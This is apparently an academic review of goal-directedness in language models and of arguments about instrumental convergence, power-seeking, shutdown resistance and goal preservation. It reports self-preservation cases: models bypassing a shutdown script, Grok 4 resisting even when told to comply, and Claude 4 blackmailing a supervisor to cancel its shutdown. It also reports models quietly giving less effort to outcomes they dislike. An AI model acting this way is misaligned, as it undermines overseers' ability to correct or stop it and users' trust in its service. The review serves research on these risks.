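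The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open floors, but only 66.6% were in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A model that had only learned to favour one direction would have done worse on some of these versions.

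The researchers also tested instrumental goals by blocking the way with a locked door, so that the model had to fetch a key before it could reach the goal. It succeeded in all 100 attempts, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these attempts, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key.

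Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress. If so, its success with the locked door is weaker evidence of instrumental reasoning than it seems, because a habit of fetching keys would also have helped it get through the door. The habit can't be the whole explanation, since the model usually left the key alone when there was no door and the key wasn't on a shortest route.

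The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each probe classified every square of the grid as agent, goal, wall or open floor. The better of two probes was right for about 70% of squares. Its accuracy peaked at 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide, where a simpler linear probe reached 39.1%. The better probe seldom missed the agent or the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well. Its best estimates of their positions were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. The activations therefore seem to contain an approximate map of the grid.

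The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's actual moves were optimal on it. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. This share ranged from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% on nearly open grids. The moves that were correct only on the decoded map were mistakes because the model's picture of the grid was wrong, not because it chose badly given that picture. A test of behaviour alone would have counted them against the model's goal-directedness.

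This explanation of the mistakes is promising but not firmly established. The real grid predicts about 87% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map does. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using a single best guess for each position, and the decoded map does better than the real grid when they allow several candidate positions. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, which could itself improve the decoded map's score. An arbitrary wrong map would also make some mistakes count as optimal, so the 57.9% figure would be more informative if compared with the figure for such maps.

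Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It identified the next move 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned in text, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% by chance. For sequences of five moves, it did better with activations from before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell during reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning may therefore shift the network's activity from representing the surroundings to representing the immediate next step.

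A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check whether the model used the map they had decoded, the researchers replaced its activations with ones from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, at particular points in the text. They haven't yet shown that the model uses the map to choose its moves. The study tests whether a model chooses good actions given its representation of the world, but it covers only one fairly small model in a setting without risk or hidden information.

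In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of a causal role. Using criteria from Bratman's theory of intention, they looked for an internal state that forms before the action, can lead to different actions in different settings, and lasts until the job is done. They gave the model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found an encoding of the upcoming job in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. They could identify the job from this encoding at least 90% of the time, three tokens (fragments of text) before the model began to write the code. When they moved the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model wrote the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases.

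The encoding lasts while the model carries out the job. A network of this type has too few layers to pass a state forward through a long stretch of text, and the evidence suggests that the model keeps rereading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the task list, the model switched to a different job about 94% of the time. Unlike a person who intends to take the night train and is disposed not to reopen the question, the model stays committed only while the instruction is there to reread. One could still call the state an intention, because the BDI agents of Rao and Georgeff also consult a stored plan at every cycle. The experiments don't test means-end coherence, which would require checking whether the model's intentions fit with one another and with its beliefs.

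### Whether models' preferences are coherent

Decision theorists require an agent to pursue its stated goal and also to make choices that fit a single utility function. *Utility Engineering* tested the second requirement in 23 models, using 500 possible outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models chose between pairs of outcomes, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers fitted a utility function to the choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle in which the model preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their prizes, as expected-utility theory requires.

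The researchers also checked whether models value some situations as means. They wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two situations could lead to a good or a bad result. Suppose the good result is worth 100, the bad one is worth nothing, and the chances of the good result are 70% from one situation and 20% from the other. An agent that valued the situations only for their results would value them at 70 and 20. The rankings of more capable models came closer to this pattern, which disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is evidence of instrumental structure in the models' stated preferences, but it doesn't show that they would act to reach the better situation.

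Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the single utility function. If a model has one ranking and its inconsistencies are random noise, then whenever it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, its choices should satisfy

$$p_{AC}\ \ge\ \max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})$$

where p<sub>AC</sub> is how often it chooses A over C. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every test, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

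Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each internally consistent, and that different ones determine its answer on different occasions. Its choices together can then form cycles, as a company board's votes can. They estimate that it takes almost five rankings to account for DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas, and one to account for Gemma 4 31B's.

Their finding is compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. If the model in the example chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would break the rule without forming a cycle. Their suggestion that models have plural values has weaker support, because the same pattern appeared in questions of fact. It took almost five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities have more people. Plural values are unlikely to explain those answers, so some of the inconsistency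 probably comes from patchy knowledge or different ways of guessing.

Wang and colleagues tested coherence by asking models to choose work they would then have to do, such as which of two questions to answer. More capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67), in line with *Utility Engineering*. Part of the trend comes from weaker models that tend to pick whichever option is in a particular position. Without the models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, and the latter could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, since a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for judging consistency, but if the trend reflects a fading position bias, it is weak evidence about whether capable models acquire settled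 ends. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also separates coherence about economic matters, such as risk and return, from indifference to economically irrelevant features, and finds a clear difference between the two.

### Whether preferences guide action

A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and never act to bring one about. *Utility Engineering* addresses this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but this still tested only what they said they would do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict outcomes in the final round of several games, where the models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions still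 differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first confirmed that a utility function fitted to each model's choices predicted 94% of its other choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Texts written for the high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons, indistinguishable from chance.

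Exhortation improved the writing, so the models could have written better texts. If they wanted the high-ranked outcomes and believed that better texts would secure them, they failed to use an obvious means of getting them. A simpler explanation is that the rankings describe how the models answer questions, not ends they pursue. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. However, offers to fund something harmful lowered quality, and those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts whose prompts named no outcome. The consequences in the prompt therefore made some difference, though this may come from training to avoid anything harmful.

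*Value Leakage* (2026) found that newer models made more attempts to send money to recipients they had said they liked. Researchers told each model to send the money through a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result if disliking an outcome reduces a model's effort more than liking one increases it. The instruction was the same each time, so a user may get less persistent service without knowing it if the model dislikes their chosen charity.

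A stricter test of expected-utility maximisation must take a model's beliefs into account. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases. In one prompt, each model estimated the probability that a patient had an illness. In another, it declared the patient ill or well, or deferred the decision. The researchers then worked out which utilities for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral best fitted the model's choices.

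Suppose these costs are 5, 1 and 0.5, and the model puts the probability of illness at 20%. Declaring the patient well has an expected cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and declaring the patient ill has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Deferring costs only 0.5, so the model should defer. Depending on the model, between 61% and 82% of decisions matched such a calculation. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting matched it in about 75% of cases, and in every case when the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate. As with the blocks, the model had an ability that it didn't fully use until prompted.

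Some models nearly always deferred, which makes high consistency easy to achieve, because a low enough cost of deferral fits almost all of their choices. Including the probability in the prompt also changed the costs implied by the models' choices, so it altered more than the models' information. The models were poor at describing their own trade-offs, since the costs they reported accounted for only 24% to 60% of their decisions. When the researchers specified the costs to use, the models' choices usually moved in the right direction, but many moved too little or too far, and some moved the wrong way. A model can therefore be fairly consistent in pursuing a trade-off that its user didn't ask for.

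### Wrong goals and erratic behaviour

When a capable model fails, it may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or its behaviour may be too erratic to serve any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure the balance by running a model many times on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

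Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the booking program has to estimate the length of a taxi ride that takes 60 minutes. If its estimate is 70 minutes half the time and 90 the other half, its average is 80, so the squared bias is 400. The variance is 100, and error-incoherence is 100/500, or 20%. If its estimate is 40 or 80 equally often, its average is correct and error-incoherence is 100%.

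Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, with at least 30 samples per question in most tests. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the researchers divided the answers to the same question by length, the longer half varied more, though it was about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Allowing models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced this share in most cases, and averaging several answers reduced it more. Agents that act in the world can seldom use averaging, because an action such as buying a ticket takes effect the first time.

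Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less erratic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As they made the networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it steadily.

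Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their data support a narrower claim, that long chains of reasoning and action made the models they tested less reliable. They count any consistent mistake as bias, including a misconception about physics, so bias doesn't necessarily indicate a wrong goal. Variance doesn't indicate the absence of a goal either, since the mouse on the icy floor is still trying to reach the cheese even though it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time.

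The tests also weren't designed to catch a wrong goal. Each task had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched it reasonably well. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect greater capability to reduce the variance and bring the model's behaviour closer to the training objective without correcting that objective. The remaining errors would then increasingly come from competent pursuit of the wrong target.

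## Whether instrumental rationality leads to power-seeking

In most experiments on goal pursuit, researchers know which goal they gave the model, but if training has produced a different goal, they may not know what it is. Several AI researchers and philosophers argue that part of the model's behaviour would still be predictable, because instrumentally rational agents with very different final goals would all try to survive and to gain resources and power. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

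### The argument for common subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will develop subgoals to get more of both. It might also copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing one would matter less.

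Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists five common subgoals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though doing so helps people with many of their goals.

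Their argument has five steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals and situations, the agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, reasons better and has more resources.
3. An instrumentally rational agent takes suitable means to its goal, and a more intelligent agent is better at recognising them.
4. So agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue survival, better reasoning and resources.
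5. People use resources that such an agent could use, and they may try to stop it, so a powerful agent may have reason to act against them.

Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that helped it do so, but if it came to expect that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits, it would turn on them at once.

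Bostrom qualifies the argument. Better reasoning has drawbacks, and an agent with access to good advice may not need it. The need for intelligence can also fall, as in the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its brain. Expansion may not benefit an agent that lacks efficient technology or competes with others as strong as itself. Bostrom is most confident in his prediction for a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could launch a single self-copying space probe and gain the resources of other solar systems with almost no further effort.

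### From useful to pursued

The move from step 2 to step 4 is the most disputed part of the argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the money matters less to him than the time it would take to earn and he would probably fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know how useful it would be to have, what the agent would have to give up to get it, how likely the agent is to succeed, and what the alternatives are. People who say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain resources often blur the difference between resources being useful to have and the system being likely to pursue them. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources on the way.

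One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with much less effort than people can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems too strict, because an hour spent acquiring computers delays almost any other project, and a more capable agent would need fewer hours. Still, the reply shows only that some costs fall as ability rises, not that they fall below the benefits.

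### An agent with random desires

Gallow tests step 4 by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He represents its desires by assigning a random number to each way the world might turn out. Every world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and learning one number gives no information about the rest. Sia maximises expected utility.

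In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Seizing a power station has no advantage over dancing the Macarena. When there are three or more options, however, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread in the possible expected utilities of an option A is

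$$\sigma_A=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where σ is the spread for a single world and P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability of world W if Sia chooses A. An option that leads to one world for certain has a spread of σ. An even gamble between two worlds has a spread of about 0.71σ, because a high number for one tends to offset a low number for the other. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small: in Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

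This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what it would decide after becoming more intelligent, so enhancing itself may leave more to chance. Gallow also finds that in many decisions Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, which does match an item on the list. The last of his three biases is towards choices that leave Sia more options later.

### What it is worth to keep options open

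A version of the booking program shows how this bias works. Suppose the program has its own preferences among four cities, and nobody knows what they are. Today it can buy a non-refundable ticket to Berlin, or a pass that lets it choose tomorrow between Hamburg, Munich and Vienna. For each of those three cities, the program is as likely to prefer Berlin as the other city. But it will buy the Berlin ticket only if it prefers Berlin to all three, which has a probability of 25%. So there is a 75% chance that it will buy the pass.

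The result is the same whether the program predicts what it will choose tomorrow or commits today to a complete plan. In the first case, it compares Berlin with the best of three cities. In the second, three of its four possible plans begin with the pass.

Now suppose the pass costs more than the ticket. Let the value of each city be equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and let c be the extra cost on the same scale. The probability that the program buys the pass is then

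$$\Pr(\text{pass})=\frac{3}{4}-c+\frac{c^4}{4}$$

At an extra penalty of 0.25, the probability is about 50%, so the bias is gone. At 0.5, it is about 27%. To predict whether an agent with unknown goals will keep its options open, we therefore need to know the penalty for doing so.

A bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. With at most four rounds, Sia has five plans: stop at once, or play until it has survived one, two, three or four rounds. Four of the five plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it has an 80% chance of risking its life at least once.

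Gallow concludes that the three biases give some reason to worry but don't support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would leave Sia with more choices, since other people's actions constantly force new decisions on an agent.

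His model may understate how useful resources are. Because the strengths of Sia's desires are independent, how much it wants a world with a million paperclips is no evidence of how much it wants a world with a million and one. Many goals that people might give a machine, or that training might produce, instead favour more of something, and resources help an agent get more of it. But anyone who relies on this point is no longer arguing from ignorance of the agent's goals.

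### Power as a wider range of outcomes

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the assumption of independence. It assumes only that the unknown utility function doesn't favour any outcome in advance, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. It defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about.

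Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the wider position, because it loses nothing and may gain something. If the wider position extends the range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, because it contains a slightly better lottery than the best one in the narrower position, with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the wider position.

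Survival roughly fits this definition. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which should have much the same results as being destroyed, but it also has other options. Free information fits too, since an agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because they don't literally help with every possible end.

In most real choices between positions, each offers something the other lacks. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome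 worth 1 and the rest worth 0, has an expected value of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Neither position therefore gives more power in a sense that would predict an agent's choice when nothing else is known about the agent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids the problem because no expected-utility maximiser could do better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The argument is therefore more informative about an AI system with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about one with many strong rivals, for which seeking power would be risky and might rule out some of its other goals. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in some sense, but that this may be of limited use in predicting behaviour.

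Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that agents with random goals tend to prefer having more options, and neither shows that such agents would give up much to get them. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He leaves open how likely such an agent would be to seek power if it would probably fail and lose a lot by failing, which is the probability one would most want to know. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

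### More resources than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument depends on an unexplained idea of what it is to "promote" a goal. The argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The natural reading is that acquiring them makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this leaves open which alternative it should be compared with.

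The obvious answers fail. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Or suppose that a letter to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee him the job, and that he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head then makes success no more likely than not writing to the head, although it guarantees success. Sharadin's solution is to say that an action φ promotes a goal G only *rather than* some other action ψ:

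$$\Pr(G\mid \varphi)>\Pr(G\mid \psi)$$

One version of Bostrom's premise is that acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. This is true, but it gives an agent a reason to do something dangerous only when those are its only options, and people could prevent that by making moderate resources easy to get. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but it doesn't promote every goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also argues that the premise still fails if promoting a goal means bringing the world closer to matching it.

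Bostrom has a partial answer. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use further resources to check its count again and again, each time adding a tiny amount to its probability of success. With a million dollars, the gum buyer could likewise guard against finding the shop closed. But Bostrom says the paperclip agent would keep checking only if no other action had a higher expected utility. And someone who first sets out to make a million dollars won't have any gum today. Sharadin's objection is therefore strong for goals that are easy to reach or have a deadline, but weaker for an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, if resources are easy to acquire.

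### Resistance to being switched off

If an AI system misbehaves, people might simply switch it off. Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that the system would resist, because being switched off would make it less likely to achieve its goal. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this reply is missing several assumptions.

An agent may have many goals, and survival can serve one while conflicting with another. Suppose the booking program has two goals, to get its user to Berlin and to respect her instructions. If she tells it to shut down, staying on helps with the trip but goes against her instruction. Predicting what it will do requires knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each. The argument for existential risk also requires that agents resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would severely set back many goals,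 so the argument has to assume that the agent cares little about human welfare or cares more about something else.

Thornley, the critic of coherence theorems, proves that under certain conditions an agent will try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. One condition is that the agent has no preference for or against interfering with the button in itself. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to obey a request, and may also treat the request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous.

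That evidence can have a large effect. Suppose a program values finishing its work at 10, shutting down at 0 and causing a disaster at −1000. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, continuing has an expected value of about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 2%, the expected value falls to about −10, and it should shut down. This result depends on the program regarding the disaster as bad, which is what is in dispute. So instrumental rationality alone doesn't lead an agent to either resist or accept shutdown.

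Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which suggests that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would often avoid shutdown. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, no matter how the function behaves elsewhere. Thorstad thinks this ignores how models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake because none appeared in its training data. He is right that models don't generalise at random, but they can still generalise badly, as the program that learned to buy the cheapest ticket did.

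One proposed safeguard uses the preferential gaps that Thornley defends. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they would have no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad objects that such agents can forgo large gains. In his example, an agent has two steps in which to collect coins, but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. Cullen and colleagues' agent is trained to choose at random between the shorter and the longer run, and would do so even if the longer one offered a thousand times as many coins. Whether the safeguard is worth this loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it.

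### Experiments on self-preservation

The most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they told the models that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

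Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, but in only 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over every other.

These results look like instrumental convergence, since a model that has been shut down can't finish its maths problems. The main rival explanation is that the models misunderstood which instruction mattered more. Their users had asked them to solve the problems and hadn't said that they wanted the shutdown to go ahead. Researchers at Google DeepMind found support for this explanation when they told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared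 when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them. An agent that valued survival as a means to its own ends should have resisted at least as much after learning that it was about to be wiped.

In another experiment, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Confusion about a command can't easily explain blackmail, so this is better evidence that a model will sometimes act against people to avoid being shut down. But the test doesn't establish what end the model was pursuing, or whether it would do the same in a less contrived situation.

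Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. He denies that this makes resistance likely when the result would be a catastrophe. The maths task involved no serious harm, and once the models had clear instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. That is a reasonable reading of these experiments, though the absence of harm also limits how reassuring they are. They don't show that a model would accept shutdown if it had a strong reason of its own to continue. Researchers could separate the explanations better by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when a model could no longer be resisting to finish the maths.

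### Subgoals that follow from the task

Designers choose an AI system's task, training method and setting rather than drawing its goals at random, and these choices influence which subgoals are useful to it. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) builds its account on this fact. Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature, which have their ends within themselves, from artefacts, whose ends come from their makers and users. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is. Wood has no tendency of its own to become a bed, but once a carpenter sets out to make one, the wood has to form something stable and roughly level. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that certain things must be so if the end is to be achieved.

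On Fourie's account, many instrumental goals arise in the same way. If designers train a system for long-term planning and then use it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to do its job, though nobody told it to. Other behaviour that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal arises by accident, when training data, a user's request and other software interact in a way nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of such an accident is a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

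Fourie concludes that designers should manage instrumental goals instead of treating each one as a bug to remove. They can change the task, restrict what the system can do, or reduce how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agent would need three hours to obtain extra computers, which would then cut its remaining work by a tenth. The computers are worth getting only if more than 30 hours of work remain. An agent that plans one day at a time has no reason to get them, so its designers don't have to make it averse to acquiring them.

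Such subgoals are less inevitable than the comparison with the bed suggests. A bed has to be stable, but an agent can usually finish its work without extra computers, even if they would help. As Gallow argued, whether it pursues them depends on what it would have to give up to get them. Designers can also include obeying shutdown requests in the goal they give an agent, so that resisting shutdown no longer serves that goal.

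Shortening the planning period also limits what an agent can do. An agent that plans one day at a time can't organise a month's work on a manual. A person or another program has to divide the manual into daily tasks and keep track of overall progress. If a program does this, it has a month-long goal and may have a reason to acquire the computers.

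## Whether instrumental rationality requires keeping one's goals

An agent that needs a month to write a manual has to keep wanting to write it for that month. Bostrom therefore included keeping one's final goals in his list of common subgoals, and Omohundro predicted that almost all AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. AI researchers who think of rationality as maximising expected utility usually say that an agent that drops its goal has made a mistake. On the view that instrumental rationality is coherence between an agent's ends and means, an agent can drop its goal without making a mistake.

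### The argument for keeping a goal

Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips and can rewrite itself to want to make cakes instead. It predicts that it would then make cakes, and that the world would contain fewer paperclips. Because it still wants paperclips when it compares these outcomes, it keeps its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* identifies two assumptions behind this argument: the agent cares only about maximising its utility function, and it is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function.

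On this argument, the machine keeps its goal for the same reason it keeps its tools, so it should change the goal whenever doing so would produce more paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which may make it easier to strike deals with other agents. An agent that expects blackmail could also give itself an enormous aversion to giving in, and let potential blackmailers see the change. Both agents judge the change by their old goals, but afterwards they have different goals and may refuse something that would have served the old ones.

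### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality. People who expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals rely on means-rationality, since they usually also hold that it could have almost any final goal. So if a machine makes a mistake by changing its goal from making paperclips to making cakes, the mistake must be about means.

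An agent makes a mistake of instrumental rationality when it has a goal and fails to take a means the goal requires. A machine with the goal of making paperclips takes the required means until it switches goals. After that it makes no paperclips, but it no longer has that goal. According to Southan and colleagues, the machine never has the goal while omitting something the goal requires.

They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. They also don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. They deny only that dropping a goal in itself makes an agent irrational. This fits the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence, on which an agent can restore coherence by giving up its end.

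Defenders of goal preservation often appeal to Gandhi, who would surely have refused to let anyone make him willing to commit murder. Southan and colleagues can explain his refusal in another way. Gandhi believed that murder was wrong, and that belief may have given him a reason not to become a murderer. People may also be worse off without a goal that matters to them. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold even for machines with no moral beliefs and no well-being, so Gandhi is a poor example. But the paperclip machine's reason for keeping its goal was that there would otherwise be fewer paperclips, which has nothing to do with morality or well-being.

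### Marian's button

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no wish to paint. Southan and colleagues hold that she is never instrumentally irrational, because she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it when she does nothing about the wall on the second.

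Critics reply that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't ensure now that it will later lack the means it needs. Marian would be irrational to give away her brushes on the first evening, because she would wake up wanting to finish the wall and be unable to. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal, the wall stays unfinished too, but she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

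Critics reply that instrumental irrationality consists in not taking the means one believes necessary to an end one still has, whether or not one achieves the end. A student who thinks he must study to pass but doesn't study is irrational even if he passes by luck. A runner who trains sensibly and then breaks her ankle isn't irrational, although she fails to achieve her goal. On the first day, Marian is irrational in the same way as the student, whether or not she will care about the wall the next day.

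This rejoinder seems right. Marian intends to finish the wall, believes that she will do so only if she now intends to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. Means-end coherence forbids this combination, and its definition has no exception for means that consist in keeping an intention. It also doesn't matter whether she has started painting. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero argues against Tenenbaum that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before she begins any action to carry it out.

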